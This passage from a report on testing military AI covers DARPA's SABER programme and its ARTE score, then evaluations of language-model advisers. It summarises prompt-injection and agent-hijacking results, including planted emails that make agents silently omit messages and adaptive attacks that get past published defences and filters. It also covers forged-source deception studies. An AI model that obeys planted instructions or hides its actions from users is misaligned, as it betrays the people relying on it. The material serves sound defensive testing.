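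Speed is a good measure of a vehicle's uncertainty, because a vehicle that stops for a minute in front of every suspicious shadow loses speed even if it never misidentifies anything. But an enemy could lure a vehicle down the wrong road at full speed, and average speed would not show the harm unless the organisers count only progress towards the goal.

The number of completed missions is closer to what a commander cares about, but it depends on how the organisers define a mission. A drone that photographs an inflatable decoy tank and returns might count as a success.

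The ground exercise may use vehicles from RACER, a DARPA programme for fast off-road driving. A question in the FAQ assumed it would, and DARPA did not correct the assumption, replying only that the red team would need to affect several sensors. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes four RACER vehicles that searched for a simulated enemy in Kentucky, with a human approving any shot. Testers thought the vehicles were ready to deploy, but the article doesn't mention any attempt to deceive their sensors.

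SABER leaves out language models and other generative AI. For the hypothetical drone, it would cover the recognition model and the flight software but not the language model that writes advice to the officer.

### Awards and results so far

DARPA expected to begin in early November 2025, but the first known awards came in February 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract and Lockheed Martin a $4.7 million contract that month. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

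DARPA does not appear to have published any SABER results. If the 24 months began in February 2026, the ground exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. Outsiders may never see the full findings, because much of the work is secret and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish. SABER indicates what the Pentagon thinks it doesn't know, but there is no public evidence yet that its method finds more faults than older ones.

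### The ARTE score

The programme judges its red team by a score called ARTE, for AI red team effectiveness:

*ARTE = 1 / (aP + bT + cC)*

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so 1 means no harm and 0 means total failure. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of generating and delivering the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to one and reflect what matters in the operation. A higher score means a more effective red team. The expected scores in the solicitation are 10, 20 and 40 per cent above the baseline in the second, third and fourth experiments.

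The following figures are invented and don't come from DARPA. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost. The drone normally completes 80 per cent of its missions, and an attack reduces this to 48 per cent, so *P* is 48 / 80 = 0.6. If *T* is 0.5 and *C* is 0.4, the score is:

*1 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.4) = 1 / 0.525 = 1.90*

A 40 per cent improvement would raise the score to 2.67. With time and cost unchanged, *P* has to fall to 0.3, so the drone completes only 24 per cent of its missions. The table compares this with other ways to score.

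| Attack | Missions completed | P | T | C | ARTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 48% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.90 |
| Does more damage | 24% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.67 |
| Same damage, faster and cheaper | 48% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.67 |
| Stops every mission, at the maximum time and cost | 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Free and instant, with no effect | 80% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

At these weights, an attack that does nothing scores higher than one that cuts completed missions from 80 to 48 per cent, and the same as one that stops the drone altogether. No red team would submit an attack with no effect, but the same flaw can lead a team to choose cheap, weak attacks when an enemy would willingly pay for a strong one. The team can also reach the 40 per cent target by working faster and spending less, without doing any more damage to the drone.

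DARPA partly addresses this in its solicitation, which says the score should show the range of possible trade-offs and lets the weights change between exercises. Speed and cost matter because an enemy is more likely to use an attack he can afford and prepare in time. But a single score doesn't show which of the three quantities changed, so anyone deciding whether to field the drone would need to see them separately.

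The target also measures the red team's progress and is a poor guide to the system's safety. A team with a poor baseline can improve by 40 per cent and still miss serious faults, and a team that starts well may have little left to improve. Bastian calls the inverse of the score a proxy for operational security risk, but the inverse falls as attacks become more damaging, quicker or cheaper, so a low value would mean high risk.

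The right weights depend on the enemy. The engineer platoon in the wood has six weeks and thirty soldiers, so it can accept a slow, labour-intensive attack. If the test team gives performance a weight of 0.8 and time and cost 0.1 each, the original attack scores 1.75 and doing nothing scores 1.25. The team would need to give time a much heavier weight for an enemy who has ten minutes before the drone arrives, and would then have to set a minimum level of damage for an attack to count.

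## Testing language-model advisers and agents against planted text

SABER doesn't cover language models, so the drone's test team needs other methods to test the adviser that turns reports into recommendations. The adviser reads drone reports, patrol messages, intercepted radio traffic and any document that a soldier finds and scans. An enemy can write some of that text without access to the command post's network.

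Suppose a patrol finds a notebook in an abandoned lorry. It may contain a planted instruction that makes the adviser stop doing what the officer asked, for example by leaving patrol reports out of its summaries. Or it may contain a *planted falsehood*, such as an invented diary in which the tanks leave the wood on Tuesday, so that the adviser works as designed but from false information. Either could lead the officer to keep his reserve in the wrong place, but they need different defences and different tests.

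### Why a filter for instructions lets lies through

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, calls the takeover of an AI agent by planted instructions *agent hijacking*. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and the material it has to read as one stream of text. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, traces agent hijacking to this lack of separation.

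A common defence is a filter, often a small model that developers train on harmless text and known attacks to detect text containing orders. The invented diary contains no orders and describes tank movements as a real diary would. If a true diary and a false one contain the same sentence, a filter that checks only the text has to pass both or block both. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as whether the drone can see tracks leading out of the wood.

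Developers can also limit what an agent can do and keep the material it reads from steering its actions. An adviser that can't send files can't leak them, whatever the notebook contains. But these measures do little against a false diary, because an adviser has to draw on the content of reports to be useful. Fact-checking has the opposite weakness, because an enemy can hide an instruction in a report whose claims are all true.

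### The Gray Swan competition

Much of the public evidence on planted instructions comes from a competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, first held in late 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed the results with CAISI in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 leading models, competing for $40,000 in prizes.

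In each scenario, an agent was partway through an ordinary task, such as sorting email or changing code. The attacker wrote part of what the agent read next, trying to make the agent take a particular harmful action. In most scenarios, the attack succeeded only if the agent's final answer also showed no sign of it. In one, a user asked for urgent messages, and a planted email made the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looked normal to the user. A tester who read only the adviser's summaries would miss the same kind of attack, so the drone's team has to compare each summary with the reports that went in and log every action the adviser takes.

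The participants found 8,648 successful attacks, with at least one against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers beat Gemini in all 37 scored scenarios and Opus in 13. General ability explained little of this. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85 per cent on a test of hard science questions, but attacks on Kimi succeeded 4.8 per cent of the time. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such comparisons can help users choose between models. (Anthropic, which makes Opus, proposed the competition and commented on its design, though participants could not see which model they were attacking.)

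The success rates count every attempt, including those by beginners, so the 0.5 per cent rate for Opus, about 60 successes in 12,000 attempts, is not the chance that an expert's attack will work. Successes against every model kept accumulating at a roughly steady pace, so a longer contest would probably have found more.

In other ways the rules favoured the attackers. They saw the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause, and the organisers had asked vendors to switch off their filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on what a single planted text can achieve. That claim seems too strong, because a state intelligence service could spend more than three weeks on one model and do better than this crowd.

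After the contest, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Opus worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. An enemy who doesn't know which model the battalion uses can therefore practise on the most robust one available to him. The drone's team should do the same, because attacks collected from a weak model could make a robust adviser look safer than it is.

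One attacker can also matter more than many others combined. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that between them worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

These figures are already dated. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer model, Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026. Developers receive the attacks on their own models and can train against them. The first analysis already showed some sign of improvement, with the rerun attacks working 45 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

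### From 11 to 81 per cent on the same model

CAISI's hijacking evaluation shows how much the measured success rate of attacks depends on whether the attackers have studied their target. It used AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich in which an agent does simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks.

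The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used a random selection of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and tested them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an enemy may not need to know exactly what the battalion uses its adviser for. Two suppliers could truthfully report 11 and 81 per cent for the same system, so a buyer would have to ask who attacked it and how.

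Repeating the attacks also raised their success rate across five harmful tasks, from 57 per cent on the first attempt to 80 per cent when CAISI allowed 25 attempts, because a language model can respond differently to the same text each time. An enemy could make repeated attempts by leaving notebooks in 25 lorries.

The 57 per cent was an average across attacks whose success rates varied widely. Attacks often got the agent to download and run a malicious program, which would let an intruder do almost anything on the user's computer. They rarely got it to steal and delete the user's files, but even one success would be a disaster. The drone's team should therefore report a separate rate for each harmful action, such as dropping a patrol report or sending the battalion's positions to an outside address.

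### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt to them. The researchers include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences were meant to stop planted instructions, and others to stop users from getting forbidden answers from a model. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

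Two of the defences change the text that the model receives. Spotlighting marks which parts to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. The success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks was as low as 1 per cent, but it rose above 95 per cent against both defences when a program tried many variations and kept improving the best ones. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained on examples of planted instructions, rose from 2 to 96 per cent. Three of the four filters let through more than 90 per cent of attacks, and the fourth let through 71 per cent.

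MELON, another defence, runs a task twice, the second time without the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action both times, since the action probably came from the material it read. Attackers who knew the full design got past MELON 95 per cent of the time, and keeping the design secret lowered that to 76 per cent.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 people. On a selected set of cases, the search program succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded on all of them. Although this compares one program with a crowd, it is a good reason not to rely on automated attacks alone.

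A fixed test set measures resistance to the attacks in the set. Developers can train on those attacks, or on similar ones, until almost none succeed, but that is weak evidence that the adviser would resist an attack nobody has written yet. Like a scripted enemy, a fixed set is still useful for checking updates. To judge how secure the adviser is, the drone's team needs people who know its defences and have time to work around them.

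The retest doesn't predict what would happen in a war, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, against the filters, a score showing how suspicious each attempt looked. The enemy platoon would get no such score from the battalion's adviser, though it could practise on a copy of the filter if the battalion used a public one. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

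### Agents that read false sources

Those experiments all concern instructions. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested how agents handle a lie, using four miniature internets with 15,476 articles on 77 sites. The articles described invented organisations and events, so that a model could not answer from memory. Agents used a search tool to answer 587 questions, with and without a single false article at the top of the first list of results. They could search almost without limit, and several accurate articles supported the right answer.

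GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 per cent when the false article was present, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 48.4 to 16.7. The agents barely searched any further, with GPT-5's tool use rising only from 6.45 to 6.61 times per question. The models' stated confidence in their wrong answers also remained high, so an officer could not have used it to spot the problem.

People using the same search tool scored 98 per cent without the false article and 93 per cent with it. The sample was small and came from only one of the four miniature internets, but these scores show that the questions could be answered from the available evidence. The experiment used a plain prompt and models that developers have since replaced. An agent told to corroborate every important claim might do better, but Shah and Ozgur leave that question open.

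An attacker can sometimes mislead a model with true information. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested search agents by giving them accurate documents that answered a slightly different question from the user's. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across 12 combinations of model and test, and by 17.3 points in the worst case. For the drone's adviser, such a document might be a truthful report about a neighbouring wood, or about the right wood a week earlier. A fact-checker would find no error in it. An enemy could bring about such a report by letting a patrol search an empty wood nearby.

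In *Synthetic Web*, the false article stayed the same whatever the agent did. In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the attacker improve its forged documents over several rounds and told the defending agent about the tricks from the previous round. They also scored two failures separately: adopting the forged claim, and failing to reach a conclusion because the sources conflicted.

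On one set of questions, the accuracy of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 88 per cent to between 9 and 13 per cent by the third round, depending on the test condition. The accuracy of GLM-5.1, another Chinese model, fell only from 92 per cent to between 79 and 82 per cent on the same questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 adopted the forged claim just 6 to 11 per cent of the time, which explains only a small part of its fall. A test that counted only adopted lies would have made it look fairly safe. Adopting the lie and failing to decide correspond to the two aims of military deception, which are to create false certainty and to create doubt.

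### How close this comes to intelligence work

Most of these agents used web pages from unfamiliar publishers to answer factual questions that had a single right answer. An intelligence officer often has no right answer to check against, but knows more about the sources, such as which patrol leader exaggerates. The adviser could do better or worse than the search agents, depending on whether it receives the officer's knowledge of the sources and uses it.

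*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a research review, says verified intelligence must let a reader trace every claim to its source, give accurate confidence levels, show disagreements between sources, and be checked by an analyst for errors and hostile material. None of the papers in the review shows a language model fully meeting that standard. None measures whether people make better decisions with the model's help, although that is the reason for having an adviser.

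In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the invented adviser's job. They turned 136 engagements fought since 1945 into anonymous scenarios and asked nine models what to do. They scored each recommendation on its choice of target, use of resources, timing and protection of the model's own side. In some runs they replaced between 20 and 80 per cent of the tactical facts with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources.

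This tests the right output, but the program picked the facts to replace at random. An enemy would choose the few facts that matter and make the false reports support each other. The scoring is also questionable because the three language models that acted as judges were among the nine being tested. To limit the judges' discretion, Li and colleagues gave them checklists written by experts in military law.

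### A test for the invented adviser

The officer asks the adviser where to put his reserve. The adviser receives 40 reports, each from a different source. Four of the sources are false, and all four indicate that the wood is empty. The enemy platoon cannot get into the command post, but it can coach villagers whom patrols are likely to question, send false radio messages for the battalion to intercept, and leave the notebook in the lorry.

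One false source in ten can be enough to mislead an adviser, because few of the 36 honest reports concern the wood. Suppose only three do: a patrol heard engines, a forester saw fresh tracks, and the drone photographed a gun barrel under netting. The other 33 describe roads, bridges and the weather. False sources about the wood then outnumber true ones by four to three, and an adviser that simply counts reports will get it wrong.

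The red team should also plant text for the follow-up searches the adviser is likely to make. In the threat model of *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), the attacker targets both these searches and the user's main question. For example, an adviser that looks for evidence that the tanks have left might find a false report of them on the road north.

A careful reader must still be able to get the answer right. For example, all four false reports might trace back to the same village, while the three true ones come from people who have never met. The team can check that the answer can be found by giving the reports to a few intelligence officers who don't know which are false. If the officers fail too, the team has learned only that the deception was good.

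The team needs comparison runs to find out what caused a wrong recommendation. The table below gives invented results for 100 runs of the adviser on each set of reports.

| Reports | Where the tanks are | "Guard the wood" | "Look again first" | "Send the reserve elsewhere" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 honest | In the wood | 88 | 9 | 3 |
| Four false, all agreeing | In the wood | 35 | 25 | 40 |
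| Four false, contradicting each other | In the wood | 70 | 22 | 8 |
| All 40 honest | Elsewhere | 5 | 11 | 84 |

When the lies agree with each other, they raise the number of dangerous recommendations from 3 to 40. When they contradict each other, the number is only 8, so most of the increase comes from their agreement. Engineers could respond by teaching the adviser to check whether several reports share an origin. The last row would show whether the adviser distrusts every report that the wood is empty and so ties down the reserve unnecessarily.

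"Look again first" is harder to score. It may be the best advice if a second flight takes ten minutes, but if the flight takes two hours and the reserve has to move within one hour, the enemy has gained the delay he wanted. The team should set the deadline and decide how to score each answer before the first run.

The score depends on the recommended action because the wording of a summary can mislead. One adviser might mention the tracks and the gun barrel in its fourth paragraph and still tell the officer to send his reserve away. Another might repeat the false reports but advise him to guard the wood. A scorer who only checked summaries for the false claim could pass the first adviser and fail the second. With three fixed options, the team also doesn't need a language model as a judge. This helps because Nasr and colleagues found that attacks can fool automated judges.

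The team should change the order of the reports from run to run. Shah and Ozgur put their false article first and suspect that its position mattered, but Zhang, Huang and colleagues found that misplaced evidence did more harm when it appeared later. The team could also vary the number of false sources to see whether two that agree do as much damage as four.

The same sets of reports can test a defence. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) describes a second model that reads each piece of evidence before the decision-maker does and adds a warning if the framing seems selective or misleading. If warnings reduced the 40 dangerous recommendations to 15, that would be a success only if the adviser still accepted honest reports that the wood was empty.

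Planted instructions need their own runs. The team would hide one in a report whose claims are all true, and record whether the adviser obeys it and whether any of the 40 reports is missing from the summary. The team can then combine planted instructions with false reports. If an instruction suppressed the three true reports about the wood, even an adviser that had learned to compare sources would have no true report to compare with the four false ones.

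## Testing with missing, late and contradictory information

The invented adviser can also go wrong when nobody has lied to it. A patrol's radio battery dies, a report of engines in the wood arrives after the tanks have left, or two honest soldiers count the same column differently. Field exercises produce plenty of this confusion, but by accident, so the drone's test team can't repeat it or tell how much of it the adviser can handle. The team has to start from a situation whose true state it knows, then withhold, delay and contradict reports in measured amounts.

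### Five ways to spoil a set of reports

The team can start with the 40 honest reports it already has. A short program alters copies of them and logs every change, so that two versions of the adviser can face exactly the same fog. It can spoil the reports in five ways:

- *Withholding* removes a set share of the reports, such as a third.
- *Delay* holds reports back, so that one written at 14:00 reaches the adviser at 14:40. Some copies should keep the original time and others lose it, to find out whether the adviser makes any use of a report's age.
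- *Honest error* changes a detail as a tired soldier might, by misreading a map square or counting one lorry twice.
- *Disagreement* adds a sincere report that contradicts another.
- *A cut link* removes everything that passes through one radio relay for a set time.

Withholding reports at random and cutting a link can remove the same share of reports but do very different damage. Only three of the 40 reports concern the wood. If each independently has a one-in-three chance of being lost, the adviser loses all three in about 4 per cent of runs (1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3). If all three pass through one relay that is down a third of the time, it loses them all in 33 per cent of runs. A team that only withheld reports at random would therefore underestimate the risk of losing all three by a factor of nine.

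Withholding reports at random also ignores why many real reports go missing. A patrol that has run into the enemy is more likely to fall silent than one that has found an empty road, so the missing reports may be the ones about the tanks. The team should include runs in which a report is more likely to be lost the closer its sender is to the wood.

Errors can also lean in one direction. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, recalls that American units in Vietnam exaggerated enemy casualties and played down their own to please their superiors. Robert McNamara's Pentagon used those body counts to measure progress, although a later study found that only 2 per cent of American commanders thought them an effective measure. More reports would not have corrected the bias. If ten patrols each miscount at random, their average is roughly right, but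 if all ten add 30 per cent, the average is 30 per cent too high. A test that includes only random mistakes therefore makes any adviser that works by averaging look more reliable than it is.

### A grid of 18 conditions

The team must then decide how to combine these problems. Suppose it chooses three levels of withholding (none, a third and two thirds of the reports), three delays (none, 30 minutes and two hours), and honest disagreement present or absent. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 conditions. The team writes 20 tactical situations and runs each one under every condition, so that no condition gets easier situations than another. This takes 360 runs.

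The figures in this table are invented. Each shows in how many of 20 situations the adviser recommended the right place for the reserve.

| Reports withheld | Sources disagree? | No delay | 30 minutes | Two hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 18 | 17 | 15 |
| None | Yes | 17 | 15 | 11 |
| A third | No | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| A third | Yes | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| Two thirds | No | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Two thirds | Yes | 6 | 4 | 2 |

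A team that varied one thing at a time would run only six of these conditions. It would find that the adviser gets five fewer situations right with a third of the reports withheld, three fewer with a two-hour delay, and one fewer with disagreement. If these losses added up, the adviser would still get nine situations right with all three problems at once, but in the grid it gets three.

The losses compound because each problem removes a remedy for another. When two patrols disagree, the adviser can settle the matter with a third report or a fresher one, unless the third is withheld and the fresher one is delayed. Disagreement on its own looks almost harmless because the adviser can still use both reports, but across the whole grid it reduces the share of right answers from 58 to 42 per cent.

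Real accidents also result from combinations of causes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. According to the Brookings Institution, a Royal Air Force inquiry blamed several factors, including how the Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing, the batteries' autonomous operation and the Tornado's failure to broadcast. The crew might have survived if any one of these had been different.

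With only 20 runs per condition, a score of 9 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26 to 66 per cent, so the difference between a 9 and a 7 in the table means very little. The comparison between agreement and disagreement is more reliable because it has 180 runs on each side.

The grid also grows quickly. Adding three levels of honest error, and a cut link that is present or absent, raises it from 18 conditions to 108, which need 2,160 runs. At a minute each, a language model could finish them in a day and a half, but that is far too many to fly with a real drone. The team could test nine of the original 18 conditions and still cover every *pair* of settings at least once. But it might miss the worst failures, since some occur only when three problems combine. A better plan is to run the full grid on stored reports and take the three or four worst conditions to the exercise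 ground.

### Confidence that doesn't fall with accuracy

An adviser that does badly with poor information is less dangerous if it gives a fair warning. *Calibration* is agreement between how confident a system says it is and how often it is right. A well-calibrated adviser that says "80 per cent" in a hundred cases is right in about 80 of them. The simplest measure of the error is:

*overconfidence = average stated confidence − percentage of answers that are right*

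Suppose the team runs the adviser on 100 situations, first with every report and then with a third withheld.

| Reports | Average stated confidence | Right answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 90% | 88 of 100 | 2 points |
| A third withheld | 87% | 62 of 100 | 25 points |

The adviser's accuracy falls by 26 points and its stated confidence by only 3. An officer who learned to trust it in training, when every radio worked, would have almost no warning that its advice had become much worse. Calibration measured only in a clean test is therefore of little use, so the team should measure it in every condition of the grid.

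An average can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose an adviser gives answers with 95 per cent confidence in 50 cases and is right in 40 of them, then gives answers with 55 per cent confidence in another 50 and is right in 35. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 75 per cent, so its average overconfidence is zero. But its confidence was 15 points too high in the first group and 15 points too low in the second, so an officer who relied on it would trust the adviser most in the cases where it was overconfident. Testers avoid this by sorting the answers into bands of confidence and checking each band separately.

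### Letting the adviser decline

*Abstention* means a system declines to answer when its information is too poor. Suppose the team repeats the runs with a third of the reports withheld, but lets the adviser reply "not enough information". The adviser answers 50 of the 100 cases and gets 45 right. Errors fall from 38 per cent of its answers to 10 per cent, but half the cases go unanswered.

To judge whether the adviser gives up too many right answers by declining 50 cases, the team can look at how it did on those cases when it had to answer all 100. It got 62 right in total, and 45 of those were in the 50 cases it still answers. The 50 it declines therefore included 17 right answers and 33 wrong ones. If it had declined 50 cases at random, its remaining answers would have included about 31 right and 19 wrong, so in this example it is good at picking out the cases it would get wrong.

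The rest depends on what each result is worth. Count a right recommendation as +1, a wrong one as −*w*, and a refusal as 0:

*answer everything: 62 − 38w*

*decline half: 45 − 5w*

Declining is better whenever *w* is more than 17/33, or about 0.5, which means a wrong answer need only do slightly more than half as much harm as a right one does good. But in war, a refusal usually does some harm too. If a right answer and a wrong one matter equally, answering everything scores 24, and declining half the questions scores 40 minus the penalty for 50 refusals. If each refusal does more than about a third as much harm as a right answer does good, the officer is better off with the less reliable adviser. An enemy could also exploit a cautious adviser by jamming the relay until the adviser stops answering, which is another reason to set the penalty for delay before the test.

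The adviser also needs a rule for when to decline to give advice. A rule such as "decline below 80 per cent confidence" may rarely take effect if the adviser's stated confidence barely changes when a third of the reports are missing. How many of the expected reports arrived, how old they are and whether they agree are more promising signals. The team should also test the rule on complete reports, because an adviser that declines 40 cases in 100 even then is not much help.

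Language models have often invented an answer when they should have declined. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite HalluLens, a test on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. When asked about things that don't exist, the models made something up as much as 94 per cent of the time. Developers have replaced many of these models since the test came out in 2025, so the figures may not describe a current adviser. The drone's team can easily run a similar test by asking for the latest report from a patrol that doesn't exist, or from a real one that has sent nothing all day.

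### The Air Force experiment and Project Maven

The best-known military example of a system that stayed confident while its accuracy fell sharply is an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program, which Military Times dates to 2021. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article in Defense One, the program first used data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was 90 per cent confident but right perhaps 25 per cent of the time. He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

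The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so we can't tell which change made the program perform worse. A few more tests with other combinations, such as one missile from overhead and several from the side, could have separated their effects. The only evidence is also a general's spoken summary, which didn't give the number of images. Still, the case shows that a program that did well when conditions matched its training can do much worse when they don't, even without any enemy action.

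Project Maven, the Pentagon's main programme for finding targets with AI, fielded its first models in Somalia at the end of 2017. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. After a contractor helped them, it sometimes spotted people and vehicles, and on one raid it found someone in the bushes whom every human watcher had missed. Even then, more than half of its detections were wrong.

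Later figures were better but still depended heavily on the weather. The Kyiv Independent, citing figures Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, falling to 30 per cent in snow. Snow also makes tanks harder for people to see, so a fair comparison would need the soldiers' score on the same snowy images. If their score also fell by half, the problem would lie mostly in the images, and training on winter images would help less than a better sensor.

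These numbers are now old. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says that the software platform built on the project has improved dramatically since a 2023–2024 series of exercises, and that American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. The paper measures the improvement in speed and staff. A targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. But the paper gives no newer accuracy figure for clear weather or for snow.

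### Why a model may give no warning

A recognition model typically converts its raw scores into percentages that add up to 100. A common formula is:

*confidence in a label = e^(score for that label) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all labels*

Here *e* is a constant, about 2.72. Suppose the drone's model has three labels, and a clear summer photograph of a tank scores 8 for "tank", 4 for "lorry" and 2 for "tractor". The formula gives 98 per cent confidence in "tank". In snow, few of the features the model was trained to detect are visible, and the scores drop to 1, −3 and −5. The confidence is still 98 per cent, because it depends only on the differences between the scores, which haven't changed. Real scores seldom fall so evenly, and confidence often drops a little in strange conditions, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it will. Adding a label for "none of these" mainly helps with objects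 similar to the examples that developers collected for that label.

The National Academies conclude that AI models cannot reliably detect when data fall outside what they trained on. They also warn about gradual changes, such as dirt building up on a sensor or a landscape changing in satellite images, and about updates to a sensor's software. Improving a drone's camera software could therefore make its recognition model perform worse, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

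Developers can try to catch such changes with a monitor, a separate program that checks the model while it is in use. The National Academies suggest that testers make a model fail on purpose and see whether the monitor detects it. The drone's team could replay one flight fifteen times, adding more simulated dirt to the lens each time. If the model's accuracy falls below the acceptable level on the sixth replay but the monitor raises its alarm only on the fifteenth, the battalion would get bad reports without warning at all the levels of dirt in between. In the field, the monitor doesn't have the correct answers to compare with the model's, so it has to rely on indirect signs, such as a change in average brightness or a rise in sightings that the thermal camera doesn't confirm. The team should also count false alarms, because officers will soon ignore a monitor that raises an alarm whenever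 a cloud passes.

Language models have a different problem with missing data. A report that never arrives leaves no trace in the text, so 27 reports can look as complete as 40. The team could test a simple remedy by giving the adviser a list of every source it should have heard from, with the time of last contact. If the list cut the invented adviser's overconfidence from 25 points to 10, it would be an easy improvement. If it made no difference, the team would have good reason to doubt that the adviser accounts for gaps at all.

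Scarce data affects both training and testing. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator quoted in the Defense One article, says that models become brittle when their training data has too much of one viewpoint and too little of others. Pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are harder to get than film of pedestrians for driverless cars. Developers increasingly fill the gap with artificial images made from real ones. If testers use the same software to make their images of snowy tanks, the test may contain the same unrealistic snow as the training set, and the model could pass without having been tested on real snow.

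### Plans that leave out a fact

Planning tools can overlook a fact that an experienced officer would consider. In the summer of 2025, the US Air Force held an experiment near Las Vegas called DASH-2, in which teams matched aircraft and weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the AI tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the AI's plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude says that a tool might, for example, choose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

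The developers had only two weeks to build the tools, and Claude expects later versions to make fewer such errors. In DASH-1, an earlier experiment in the series, planning was reportedly seven times faster with no added mistakes. Neither account gives an error rate for DASH-2 or specifies whether the tools were language models, so the experiment is weak evidence about the invented adviser. It does suggest a useful test, in which the team runs the same case with clear skies, with thick cloud and with no weather report. If the plan never changes, the tool is not using the weather data. Tests that only remove data would miss this fault, because the plan would stay the same without the forecast and the tool would look robust.

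The decisive fact may also be in a file that nobody connects to the decision. Lawfare recounts that in March 2026, what appears to have been an American strike killed at least 175 people at an Iranian elementary school, most of them schoolgirls. Some people suspected that an Anthropic model had contributed. The Decoder, drawing on reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*, instead points to ageing databases and a missed note that the target was a school. Some targeting experts hope that automatic checks against public maps will catch such errors. To test for a similar failure, the drone's team could also withhold a fact by placing it in a database that the adviser can search but doesn't receive automatically, and record whether the adviser looks.

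Few public tests measure how well language models plan with incomplete reports. *WARBENCH* comes closest, having replaced some of the facts in its battle scenarios with conflicting ones. In *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, a 2026 interview, Jordan Schneider discusses experiments in which models play the strategy game Civilization V. He says they are terrible at second-order reasoning, which means working out how others will respond to a move. That weakness may matter when reports go missing, since an adviser that doesn't consider what the enemy is doing may treat a lack of reports from an area as a sign that the area is quiet. But the games don't isolate the effect of missing information. Schneider was launching a contest with a $25,000 prize partly because so few tests of strategic decisions exist.

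### The Pentagon's call for a test harness

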